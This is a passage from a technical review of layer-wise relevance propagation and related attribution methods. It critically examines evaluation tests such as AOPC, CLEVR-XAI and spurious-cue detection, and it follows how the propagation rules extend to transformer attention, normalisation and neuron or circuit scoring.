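Sixt and colleagues also examined Contrastive Excitation Backprop, a related method that subtracts in the final dense layer instead. It applies z-plus to that layer's weights, applies it again with the signs of the weights reversed, and passes the difference down. The relevance entering the next layer then has both positive and negative values, so the classes start out further apart. The layers below use z-plus as before. Sixt and colleagues expect the class insensitivity to return in a network with more dense layers.

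*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) computes a heatmap for every class and makes the classes compete for each pixel. A pixel keeps a positive score only if no other class gives it a higher one, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. All other scores are set to zero. When this competition was applied to gradient × input, the heatmap became almost blank as soon as any layer had random weights, whereas gradient × input alone still showed the outline of a bird.

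Competition between classes can't restore the information that z-plus has already lost, though. If the matrix product has reached rank one, each class's heatmap is the same pattern multiplied by that class's score. The class with the highest score then gets every pixel that carries relevance, and any other class with a positive score gets a blank heatmap. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the "cat" heatmap might include the dog's pixels as well.

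## How well do the explanations do on image models and small test systems?

A heatmap that hardly changes with the class can still mark pixels that the classifier uses. Researchers test this by changing the input and measuring how the classifier's score changes, or by choosing a task where they already know which part of the input matters. Each test covers particular propagation rules, and a good result for one rule is not evidence that another works.

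### Removing the most relevant regions first

If the regions with the most relevance really support the score, replacing them should lower it quickly. Bach and colleagues had tested this by flipping single pixels in black-and-white images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs. Their procedure has four steps:

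1. Divide the image into regions of 9 × 9 pixels and rank the regions by relevance.
2. Replace every pixel in the top region with a random value and record the class score.
3. Leave that region as it is, replace the next one, and continue for 100 regions, about 16% of the image.
4. Average the fall in the score over all steps and all images.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

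AOPC = average over images of (1/(L + 1)) · Σ_k (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), for k from 0 to L

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and L is the number of replacements. A larger AOPC means that the score fell sooner.

The cancelling network from earlier, f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1), shows the test at work. At (10, 1) the score is 1 and depends only on x2. The z-plus rule ranks x1 first and LRP-0 ranks x2 first. Replacing each input with zero gives these scores:

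| Order of removal | Start | After one removal | After two | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 first (z-plus) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| x2 first (LRP-0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

The test detects the z-plus error here, but it uses only the order of the features. Z-plus would have scored the same if it had given x1 a relevance of 0.51 instead of 0.91.

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images each from ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and from SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes. They tested two LRP rules, the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 and LRP-epsilon with ε at 0.01 and at 100. They compared these with the size of the gradient, a random order, and deconvolution, which passes a signal back through the weights and sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections, followed by deconvolution, and LRP-epsilon scored slightly higher than the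 alpha-beta rule. On SUN397 the gradient did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's training on MIT Places, which they say made its gradients unreliable on unfamiliar images.

The gradient was also a weak baseline. Its size doesn't distinguish a region that supports the class from one that counts against it, and removing an opposing region raises the score. The comparison didn't include gradient × input, which keeps the sign. In a ReLU network, LRP-epsilon comes close to gradient × input when ε is small, so the 2015 results don't show that departing from the gradient helps. The blurring test by Binder and colleagues is better evidence for this because several LRP variants beat gradient × input, although guided backpropagation did too.

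Samek and colleagues also compared the heatmaps' file sizes, reasoning that a good heatmap contains little noise and so compresses well. On ImageNet, the average PNG file was 154 KB for the alpha-beta rule, 164 KB for deconvolution and 177 KB for the gradient. File size is a limited measure, though, because a uniform heatmap explains nothing but would compress better than any of these.

They also followed a network for small images (CIFAR-10) during training and found that the AOPC of its heatmaps rose with its accuracy. A higher AOPC on one network than on another may therefore reflect a better network instead of a better explanation, so AOPC can be used to compare the rules only on the same network.

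### What to put in place of a removed region

Photographs don't normally contain squares of random coloured dots, so when such a square lowers the score, the cause may be the loss of the information it covers or the network's reaction to the square itself. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) raise this objection to perturbation tests in general in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*.

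The same problem arises with the cancelling network. Replacing x1 with −1 lowers the score from 1 to 0 because both hidden neurons switch off. If real inputs are never negative, this drop is not evidence of how the network treats them, but it would still count in favour of z-plus in the test.

The replacement can also change which method scores higher. For example, the linear score f = 3·x1 + x2 is 5 at the input (1, 2). Suppose x1 averages 0.9 over the dataset and x2 averages 0. The table gives the AOPC for both orders of removal.

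| Replacement | x1 first | x2 first |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Dataset average | 0.87 | 1.43 |

LRP-0 assigns (3, 2), so it ranks x1 first. It wins if the test fills in zeros and loses if the test fills in averages. Both replacements are valid. Filling in zeros measures what each value contributes in total, and filling in averages measures what is unusual about this input. So a perturbation test partly measures how well a method's reference point matches the replacement.

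Samek and colleagues chose random values because they wanted a region to count as relevant only if replacing it "in arbitrary ways" lowers the score. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. Repetition doesn't make the altered images any less unfamiliar, since all ten versions look equally unlike a photograph.

One remedy is the "Remove and Retrain" test. Researchers replace the highest-ranked pixels in every image of a dataset with an average colour, train a new network on the altered images so that it learns to handle the damage, and compare its accuracy with that of a network trained after random removal. Arras and colleagues object that this test evaluates a different model from the one the heatmaps explain. Suppose a bird's beak and its feet each identify the species, and the original network uses only the beak. A correct heatmap marks the beak, but when the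 beak is removed, the new network can learn to use the feet, and its accuracy stays high. The outline of the removed area can also reveal the class.

The problem also arises with weather data. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that weather variables depend on each other physically, so changing one alone can produce an impossible state of the atmosphere. They suggest perturbing groups of physically connected variables together, but the test then no longer ranks the variables within a group.

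### Questions about one object

Explanations can be tested without altering inputs by using a task where the relevant part of the input is known. For ordinary photographs, researchers often treat the area inside the object's outline as the relevant part, but a classifier may rely on the surroundings. Arras and colleagues cite classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach and report a herd of sheep in an empty, hilly landscape. A heatmap that marked the hills would correctly explain the second error but get no credit in a test that rewards only marking sheep.

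The CLEVR-XAI benchmark uses computer-generated scenes. Each of its 10,000 images shows between 3 and 10 simple solids that differ in colour, size, shape and material. They stand on the same grey floor in every image, so the background contains no clues. The network receives an image and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and chooses one of 28 answers. The software that generates each question also records which object the question is about, and this gives an exact mask of the relevant pixels.

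There are 39,761 simple questions about a single object. Another 100,000 questions involve counting, comparing or spatial relations, and for these the right mask depends on which objects count as relevant. For "How many objects are left of the grey cube?", the mask could cover only the cube, or the objects to its left as well. Arras and colleagues therefore provide several masks for each of these questions.

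They score heatmaps in two ways:

mass accuracy = relevance inside the mask / total relevance
rank accuracy = share of the K most relevant pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask

If the sphere covers 2% of the image, a heatmap spread evenly over the image has a mass accuracy of 0.02. A heatmap that concentrates on only part of the object can still have a high mass accuracy.

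Both measures need one non-negative number per pixel, while LRP produces a signed number for each of the three colour channels. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the channels and report the best one for each method and measure. They also tried several variants of each method and kept the best. This is a fair test of what a method can achieve, but someone explaining a real model has no known correct explanation to compare the variants against. The combined values also have no sign, so the benchmark can't detect heatmaps in which evidence for an answer is swapped with evidence against it.

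According to the 2022 journal version, as quoted in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, z-plus did particularly well among the LRP rules at marking the objects in question. This was surprising, because Sixt and colleagues had shown that z-plus loses almost all information about the output as it works back through the layers. Arras and colleagues suggested that the loss might become serious only in networks with very many layers.

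They also defended similar heatmaps for different classes. In their view, an ordinary image classifier detects every important feature in the picture whatever the class, and only the final layer combines these features into separate scores, so similar heatmaps are unsurprising. This explains why the classes share features, but it doesn't justify ignoring the final layer's weights, which determine whether a feature raises or lowers each class's score.

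### The right object for the wrong answer

Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment to find out how z-plus could do well on this benchmark. They trained the same kind of network, a relation network, which compares pairs of locations in the image. It answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, close to the original 93.3%. They then computed 1,000 z-plus heatmaps for the correct answer and compared each with a heatmap for a wrong answer of the same type, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and with a heatmap for the network's response to a different question about the same image.

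Changing the question moved the relevance to other regions, but changing the answer had no visible effect. In a pixel-by-pixel comparison of the heatmaps, on a scale from 0 to 1, a new question produced about ten times as many differences close to 1 as a new answer did.

The architecture accounts for both results. The convolutional layers reduce the image to a grid of 8 × 8 locations, and the network forms all 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs. It attaches an encoding of the question to every pair before processing them further. If the question mentions a cyan sphere, pairs that include the sphere's location match the encoding and produce larger activations. The z-plus rule divides relevance according to activations, so more of it flows to the sphere. The heatmap can therefore highlight the sphere without using the output layer's weights for any particular answer.

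The heatmaps for "sphere" and "cube" should both concentrate on the same object if the question asks about its shape, because the same rounded edge is evidence for "sphere" and against "cube". Z-plus can't show this reversal of sign, because it never produces negative relevance when it starts from a positive score. The replication therefore doesn't refute the claim about location, but it does refute the stronger claim that the heatmap explains the answer.

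Sixt and Landgraf give an example of the practical consequences. If someone altered the model's last layers so that it classified cubes as spheres, the z-plus heatmap would not reflect the change. Someone debugging the model could confirm that it used the right object but would get no hint of why the classification was wrong.

### A system with known equations

The Lorenz-63 system is a set of three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a highly simplified model of fluid convection. Its state is three numbers, x, y and z. In some regions, small differences between two states grow rapidly, which made the system a standard example of chaos. Higgs and colleagues trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to predict the state a short time ahead. Its predictions accounted for 99.99% of the variance in the test data.

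Because the equations are known, one can calculate the true derivatives of the future state with respect to the present state without using the network. Higgs and colleagues multiplied each derivative by the present value of its variable to get a physical counterpart to gradient × input. They built other references for the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

The first version used LRP-epsilon with ε = 0.1 in every layer. Two others replaced it with z-plus or LRP-gamma in the penultimate layer only. With 500 states, and three inputs and three outputs for each, every method produces 4,500 relevance values. The table shows how closely these values correlate with gradient × input on the same network.

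| LRP version | Signed values | Sizes only |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-epsilon in every layer | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| LRP-gamma in the penultimate layer | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| z-plus in the penultimate layer | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Using z-plus in just one layer changed the explanation substantially. Higgs and colleagues say LRP-gamma agreed closely because it reduces to something like gradient × input in ReLU networks. The reduction is exact only at γ = 0, and using the rule in a single layer probably also kept the difference small.

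The other methods also agreed closely with the physical references built for their type. The sizes of their attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with those references, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a reference built for another type. For LRP-epsilon, part of this agreement follows from the definitions, because the rule is close to gradient × input and the reference is the physical counterpart of gradient × input. Comparing them mainly tests whether the network has learned the right derivatives. It is weak evidence that LRP-epsilon is the right way to explain a network, since someone who preferred another reference point would have built another reference. Higgs and colleagues also say that each reference is a ground truth only for the methods it was designed to match.

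Surprisingly, for every method except the z-plus version, the explanations disagreed most with physics in the stable regions, where the network forecast best. The network needs roughly correct derivatives to forecast at all in unstable regions, because small errors grow quickly there, but it can forecast well in stable regions even with wrong derivatives. A faithful explanation of a network with wrong derivatives has to disagree with physics, so this disagreement should not count against LRP.

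The low agreement of z-plus matters to anyone who wants to know both what raises a forecast and what lowers it. Higgs and colleagues note that weather often reflects a balance of opposing processes, and a rule that follows only positive contributions distorts that balance. They consider z-plus a natural choice for a 2020 network that produced synthetic radar images from satellite and lightning data, because the network's output is never negative and its developers cared mainly about extreme values.

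### Finding models that rely on spurious cues

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the answer from the questioner's body language. Machine learning researchers use the name for models that reach the right answer through a cue unrelated to the task. Heatmaps have exposed several of these. Samek and Müller describe one in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a winning entry in the PASCAL VOC image recognition competition that recognised boats by the water around them, trains by the rails, and horses by a copyright watermark. The watermark was on many of the horse pictures, and the organisers and participants had overlooked it for years.

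One heatmap can raise the suspicion, but checking thousands by hand is impractical. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) computes a heatmap for each image of a class and clusters the heatmaps for a person to inspect. For the horse class it found four clusters. One highlighted the horse and its rider, one highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the watermark, one in portrait images and the other in landscape images.

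The classifier in this analysis was a Fisher vector model, an older technique that summarises an image's local patterns in a long list of numbers. The discovery is evidence that passing relevance backwards can be useful, but it doesn't show that z-plus or any other rule works through dozens of layers, because a Fisher vector model is not a deep network.

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2020), Anders, Weber and colleagues extended SpRAy to large datasets and deep networks, and applied it to ImageNet, a collection of faces and photographs of skin lesions. They also confirmed the suspected cues with a separate method, in which they trained a linear classifier on a hidden layer's activations to distinguish images with the cue from images without it. The classifier's weights define a direction in activation space, and the network's sensitivity along that direction indicates whether its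 output depends on the cue.

Such confirmation is necessary because a heatmap alone can wrongly suggest that a model relies on a watermark. A watermark's sharp edges strongly activate the lower layers, so a rule that largely ignores the upper layers may highlight the watermark even when the class score doesn't depend on it.

Anders and colleagues then tried to remove the model's dependence on the cue. One method adds the cue to training images of every class, so it no longer helps tell the classes apart. Another leaves the trained weights unchanged and removes the cue's direction from the activations. Both methods start from the LRP clusters, but the repair itself doesn't use relevance.

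More recent evidence is mixed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five repair methods under difficult conditions, with little data and a spurious cue that almost always accompanied the class. The validation data, which developers use to choose settings, also contained the cue. Three of the methods use explanations, and the other two are standard techniques for making models robust. All but one need labels marking which training images contain the cue, so Delzer and Bender ran those methods once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy.

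The methods that use explanations generally did better than the other two. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds training images altered just enough to change the model's decision. It uses these images instead of LRP heatmaps, so its success is not evidence for LRP. Bender had also introduced the method in 2023, so this is not an independent confirmation.

In the study, LRP supplied the heatmaps for SpRAy, which performed poorly with complex features and with groups of very unequal size. A watermark in the corner is an easy case because it is away from the object and shows up as a separate patch in the heatmap. If the cue is the object's size, the heatmap may mark the same pixels whether or not the model uses that cue. Clustering also needs enough examples, so if only a handful of horse pictures lack the watermark, their heatmaps may not form their own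 cluster.

Delzer and Bender also report that the validation data contains too few exceptions for developers to tell reliably which settings have made the model better, a problem that no explanation method removes.

Besides exposing spurious cues, LRP can help select a model's inputs. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2022 study that applied LRP to a network predicting fine-particle air pollution. A small subset of the inputs received about 80% of the relevance, and a network trained on that subset alone was not significantly worse. The subset was therefore sufficient for a good forecast, but it is less certain that the first network relied on it, because the second network could have used those inputs as stand-ins for correlated inputs that the first one used.

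### What people learn from the heatmaps

An expert looking for faults found the watermark. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi et al., 2020) tested LRP heatmaps on participants in an online study. The heatmaps helped people notice some of the image features that the network responded to, but barely helped them predict its output for new images.

Predicting a network's output takes more than knowing where the relevant pixels are. If a heatmap marks a cat's ears, the network may have responded to their shape, their colour or the texture of the fur, and these lead to different predictions for a cat with folded ears. The sign of each feature's contribution also matters, because a feature that counts against a class can decide the outcome on the next image. The heatmaps could therefore have located the evidence correctly despite the study's result.

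A better result would not have proved the heatmaps faithful either. A heatmap that only outlines the main object could help people guess an accurate classifier's output, even if it was made without any information about how the classifier works. Arras and colleagues accept user studies as evidence of usefulness, but argue that they can't replace an objective test.

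## Does local propagation still work in transformers?

The rules so far split a sum of activations times weights, and the weights stay the same for every input. Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models, contain two steps that don't fit this pattern. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and normalisation divides each feature by a number that depends on all the features.

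A transformer that reads text cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. An attention head updates a token with a weighted average of values computed from all the tokens:

y = Σ_i p_i·v_i, with p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

Here v_i is the value of token i, and s_i is a score for how well token i matches the token being updated. The score is itself the product of a "query" from the token being updated and a "key" from token i. The formula for p_i is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

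### Where conservation breaks

Suppose two tokens have values of 8 and 0 and scores of 1.10 and 0. The softmax gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 6. Gradient × input assigns 0.75·8 = 6 to the value of token 1, which already accounts for the whole output. But raising token 1's score also raises the output, with a slope of 1.5, so the score gets another 1.5·1.10 = 1.65, which brings the total to 7.65.

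Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) worked out the size of this excess in *XAI for Transformers*. For centred inputs, it depends on the covariance between the scores and the values under the attention weights. This covariance is 1.65 in the example. It counts twice in a full attention head, once for the keys and once for the query.

Normalisation causes the opposite problem. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a list of features and divides by their standard deviation, and the simpler RMSNorm divides by their root mean square. A stripped-down version divides (3, 4) by its length, 5, to get (0.6, 0.8). If the network's output is the 0.6, gradient × input assigns 0.384 to the 3 and −0.384 to the 4, for a total of zero. Doubling both inputs would leave the 0.6 unchanged, so the gradient has no overall increase to credit. For LayerNorm, Ali and colleagues prove that

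Σ_i R(x_i) = (1 − Var / (Var + ε)) · Σ_i R(y_i)

where Var is the variance of the inputs and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, only a millionth of the total relevance remains.

Together, the two errors can produce a misleading result. Ali and colleagues found that, for a transformer that classifies handwritten digits, the sum of the gradient × input scores was almost anticorrelated with the network's output.

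### Treating the computed factors as constants

Ali and colleagues repair both steps in the same way. While computing the explanation, they hold the attention weights and the normalisation's divisor at their values from the forward pass. What remains is a weighted sum with fixed weights, which LRP-0 can divide. In attention this gives the AH-rule:

share of y's relevance that goes to v_i = p_i·v_i / Σ_k p_k·v_k

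For LayerNorm the divisor cancels, and only the subtraction of the mean m matters. This gives the LN-rule:

share of y_j's relevance that goes to x_i = x_i·(δ_ij − 1/N) / (x_j − m)

where N is the number of features and δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. In code, one marks the attention weights and divisors as constants and runs ordinary gradient × input.

In the two examples, the AH-rule assigns 6 to the value of token 1, and holding the divisor constant assigns 0.6 to the 3 and nothing to the 4. Both methods conserve relevance but leave something out. Setting the 4 to zero raises the output from 0.6 to 1. Gradient × input comes close to this effect by assigning −0.384 to the 4, while holding the divisor constant misses it. Setting the 3 to zero lowers the output by 0.6, which the constant divisor matches exactly and gradient × input underestimates.

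Ali and colleagues call their rules "ad-hoc" and "conservative by design". They chose the rules because the rules conserve relevance, and then tested them. One test starts with a sentence of placeholder tokens, restores the original tokens in order of relevance, and measures the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. The same procedure works for the parts of an image or a molecule. The table shows four of the nine datasets, and higher values are better.

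| Dataset | Gradient × input | AH-rule only | LN-rule only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Emotions in tweets | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| BACE molecules | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |

Using the LN-rule and AH-rule together gave the best result on all nine datasets, and also in a second test that removes the least relevant tokens first. The LN-rule alone accounted for more than three quarters of the gain on every dataset in the first test. The AH-rule alone did slightly worse than gradient × input on IMDB and BACE. Most of the evidence for these repairs therefore supports the LN-rule's treatment of normalisation.

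Ali and colleagues used the ordinary gradient everywhere else, including at the nonlinear activations between attention layers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out this gap and uses the identity rule there, which passes a neuron's relevance unchanged from its output to its summed input. The difference matters because many transformers replace ReLU with a smooth variant, GELU. For a summed input of 1, GELU outputs 0.84 but has a slope of 1.08, so gradient × input would turn a relevance of 0.84 into 1.08.

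### Letting relevance reach the attention scores

If the attention weights are treated as constants, the explanation can't show why a head attended to one token rather than another. Suppose a model answers a question by finding the word that matches the question and copying it. The AH-rule assigns relevance to the copied word through its value vector, but passes none through the query-key match that selected the word.

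*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) therefore propagates relevance through the softmax as well. It starts with the product of attention weight and value, and gives each factor half of the product's relevance. The paper derives this split from both Shapley values and a Taylor expansion. With a baseline of zero, the two factors have equal Shapley values, because the product stays zero until both are present and whichever is added last contributes all of it. A Taylor expansion at the actual input credits each factor with the whole product, so the credits add up to twice the product, and subtracting the excess equally leaves each factor with half.

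For the softmax, they use a Taylor expansion at the actual scores:

R(s_i) = s_i · (R(p_i) − p_i·Σ_k R(p_k))

This step applies gradient × input to the relevance that has reached the weights. The table compares the methods on the example with an output of 6. None of them assigns any relevance to token 2.

| Method | Value of token 1 | Score of token 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 6 | 1.65 | 7.65 |
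| AH-rule | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| AttnLRP | 3 | 0.82 | 3.82 |

AttnLRP loses 2.18 of the 6 units of relevance here. Achtibat and colleagues assign the lost relevance to a bias. They argue that the softmax has a bias because it outputs equal positive weights even when every score is zero. Earlier attempts spread the bias over the scores or passed the relevance through the softmax unchanged, and both can be numerically unstable.

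In this single head, AttnLRP equals half of gradient × input. The factor of two matters in a full transformer because each layer's output is added to its input, and relevance that passes through this "residual" connection isn't halved. AttnLRP therefore gives less weight to routes that pass through more products. The attention score is also a product, so its relevance is split again between query and key.

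Each rule in AttnLRP has a derivation, but the reference point differs between operations. Achtibat and colleagues expand softmax at the actual input and keep a bias term. For normalisation, expanding at the actual input would lose nearly all the relevance, so they expand at zero instead, which gives a rule that passes each feature's relevance straight through. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the slope of RMSNorm at zero is 1,000. For a feature of 1 in a list whose root mean square is also 1, the expansion predicts an output of 1,000, while the true output is 1. This error doesn't affect the rule, because the rule uses only each feature's share of the predicted output, and all of that output comes from one feature. As with the z-plus rule, the derivation shows that some reference point leads to the rule, but it doesn't show that this point is the right one.

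Some choices of propagation rule have no derivation. Achtibat and colleagues use LRP-epsilon for the linear layers of language models but LRP-gamma for those of vision transformers, because they saw noise in the vision models' heatmaps but not in the language models'.

AttnLRP still needs only one backward pass, and other researchers have adopted it in that form. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes relevance by multiplying a forecasting model's input by a gradient with AttnLRP's local changes. It then averages the size of the relevance over many inputs and uses this average instead of the average squared gradient. The two averages can rank variables differently if the variables have different scales, because only relevance includes the size of the input.

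### One product, several answers

When a product is split equally at each multiplication, the result depends on where the brackets go. If q·k·v = 12, the three Shapley values are 4 each. Computing (q·k)·v and splitting each product in half gives 3 to q, 3 to k and 6 to v, while computing q·(k·v) gives 6 to q and 3 each to k and v. In "linear attention", which leaves out the softmax, programmers can multiply the matrices in either order and often pick the faster one. Switching from the first order to the second leaves the network's outputs the same but moves relevance from the values to the queries. The equal split therefore breaks implementation invariance. It is also another case in which exact Shapley values for each step don't combine into Shapley values for the whole.

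Attention rules can also disagree with the effect of deleting a token. In the example, deleting token 2 puts all the attention weight on token 1 and raises the output from 6 to 8. Token 2 therefore lowers the output by 2, but every method in the table gives it a score of zero.

If the scores are 0 and −1.10 instead of 1.10 and 0, the attention weights and the effect of deleting token 2 stay the same, but AttnLRP now gives its 0.82 to the score of token 2. This positive relevance is reasonable compared with a score of zero, since the low score keeps weight away from a token whose value is 0. It is wrong as a prediction of the effect of deleting the token. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines such disagreements between LRP and removing one input at a time.

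### Relevance for position

A transformer also needs information about the order of the tokens. Some models provide it by adding a list of numbers for each token's position to the list for the token itself. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier versions of LRP left out this information, which violates conservation and loses the relevance of a text's structure. They propose attributing relevance to positions as well as to tokens.

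Suppose a word contributes 2 to a sum and its position contributes 3. An explanation that covers only the word should assign it 2 out of 5. If the explanation attributes the combined total to the word, it assigns 5, and conservation appears to hold. Ali and colleagues checked conservation using relevance in this combined form, so their check could not detect the problem.

Many language models use rotary encodings instead, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. Position then affects only the attention scores. The AH-rule propagates no relevance to these scores, so it can't assign relevance to position in these models.

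Conservation is a reason to give position a share of the relevance, but it doesn't determine how large that share should be. The split between position and content matters whenever the order of the input carries meaning. Cell2Sentence, a family of language models for biology, represents a cell as a list of its genes, starting with the most active. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) found that relevance was concentrated on the genes at the start of the list. Scores for whole tokens can't show whether these genes matter because of what they do or because the model simply gives more weight to early positions.

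### Comparisons with other methods

Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives they tested on the language models Llama 2 and Flan-T5 and on a vision transformer. In their perturbation test, they removed features once from most to least relevant and once from least to most relevant, then measured the area between the two resulting curves. A larger area indicates a more faithful explanation, and a random ranking scores about zero.

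They also measured how much the highlighted words overlap with the correct answer when Flan-T5 answers questions about a text. The overlap was 0.39 for gradient × input and 0.69 for a version of Grad-CAM, which weights the last attention map by its gradient. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) quote 0.84 for AttnLRP in *Always Keep Your Promises*.

The overlap does not measure faithfulness, though, because a method can highlight the answer without ranking the rest of the text by its influence on the model. A method that combines attention weights from all layers with their gradients reached an overlap of 0.53, but scored −0.06 in the perturbation test on the same task, about the same as a random ranking. Integrated gradients had an overlap of only 0.16 but a perturbation score of 0.77.

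Lee and Millan Arias wanted to make LRP work on new architectures without writing new code for each one. Their method, DynamicLRP, has a propagation rule for each basic operation, such as adding or multiplying two lists of numbers. With rules for 47 operations, it covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in 15 models, including language, vision and audio models. This is evidence that the method runs on these models, but the faithfulness tests cover only four.

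On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 in a perturbation test with 1,000 images. Integrated gradients scored 0.10 and gradient × input scored about zero. Lee and Millan Arias set DynamicLRP to skip the softmax and send relevance only through the values, so its score isn't evidence for a special softmax rule. They also tuned its other settings to resemble AttnLRP, which makes the equal scores less surprising.

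On question answering, the most relevant token was inside the model's own answer for 97.5% of the questions with RoBERTa and 98.6% with Flan-T5. These figures are hard to interpret because the test included no other attribution method. RoBERTa also computes a separate score for each token as a possible start of the answer. If relevance only followed the residual connections down from the chosen token's score, it would still reach a token inside the answer, whatever other words the model had used to find it.

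DynamicLRP's rule for addition shows how little such tests can reveal about signs. For c = a + b, Lee and Millan Arias propose

R(a) = R(c) · |a| / (|a| + |b|)

This is the absolute-value rule that Bach and colleagues used as a counterexample in 2015 because it gives positive relevance even to a term that lowers the sum.

### Scoring neurons and circuits

The backward pass also gives relevance to every neuron inside the model, and researchers can check these scores by changing the neurons. Achtibat and colleagues found a neuron in Phi-1.5, a small language model, that responds to ice and cold places. In one example, switching off a neuron removed the output "Arctic", and activating others produced "Desert" or "Candy Store". These results confirm that the chosen neurons affect the output, but a few selected examples don't show how often the relevance ranking is right.

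*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) cites relevance patching (RelP), a 2025 method for finding circuits, which are sets of components in a language model that together produce some behaviour. Researchers usually look for circuits by patching, which means replacing a component's activation on one input with its activation on another and measuring how the output changes. Doing this for every component takes many forward passes. A common shortcut estimates each effect by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient. RelP replaces that gradient with LRP's modified gradient.

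LRP is easier to check when it estimates the effect of a patch than when it produces a heatmap, because anyone can make the replacement and compare the result with the estimate. The more accurate choice of gradient can depend on the component. In the normalisation example, the ordinary gradient gave a closer estimate for the 4, while treating the divisor as constant worked better for the 3.

### Choosing the rules by their scores

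Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used measurements to choose between rules. They studied transformers trained on gene activity in single cells and explained how the models' outputs identify a cell's type. To compare explanation methods, they removed genes in both orders and measured the area between the curves. These areas can't be compared across models.

| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma 2) | scGPT |
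|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with the AH-rule | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP with AttnLRP's rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient × input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

Both versions of LRP beat every other method on all three models, and gradient × input did worse than a random order on two of them. But neither version was the best on all three. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the AH-rule for Gemma 2 and AttnLRP's rules for the other two, and chose the remaining rules for each model with the same test. Only the LN-rule was part of all three combinations.

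The margins between the two versions are small, and the comparison has no error bars. Choosing the best of several combinations also tends to favour one that was lucky in the test. Such luck could explain the lead over integrated gradients on Pythia, but the lead over gradient × input is too large for that.

The choice of rule sometimes made little difference. In a model that predicts how cells respond when a gene is altered, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replaced AttnLRP's rules with the AH-rule in the upper part of the network. The new gene rankings correlated with the original ones at 0.999 when relevance went to genes in the same cell, and at 0.946 when it went to genes in all the cells the model processed together. However, the upper part has only two transformer layers, and they did not change the rules in the 12 layers below.

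They also checked this model's explanations by removing the input that specifies which gene is altered. The correlation between the predicted and true responses fell from 0.506 to 0.035. The relevance LRP assigned to that input correlated at 0.814 with the changes in the output, ignoring signs, which is good evidence that LRP measured how much the model relied on the input.

These explanations don't necessarily recover the biology. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had generated the data from an artificial network of 128 genes, so they knew which genes regulate which. They compared the relevance scores with this true network and with randomly rewired versions in which every gene kept its number of connections. Measured against the whole true network, the relevance of the altered gene's activity identified that gene's direct targets somewhat better than chance, but it didn't indicate whether the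 targets' activity would rise or fall.

They then repeated the comparison using only the six genes whose activity changed most after each alteration, since biologists rarely know a whole network. None of the scores matched the true connections significantly better than the rewired ones. LRP found genes that respond strongly but did not distinguish direct targets from genes affected indirectly. Some of this failure may be due to the model rather than LRP. Across all genes, the model's prediction error was 0.855, compared with 0.606 for a baseline that predicts the same average response to every alteration.

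## Does optimising the explanation as a whole do better?

LRP never checks a finished attribution against an objective. Montavon and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether this makes the explanations worse, in the paper that introduced deep Taylor decomposition. They compared the local rules with a first-order expansion of the whole network at its nearest root. Each image showed two handwritten digits side by side. The network had to output 100 if one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The other digit was a distractor, so a good heatmap should mark only the target digit.

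### Two small networks

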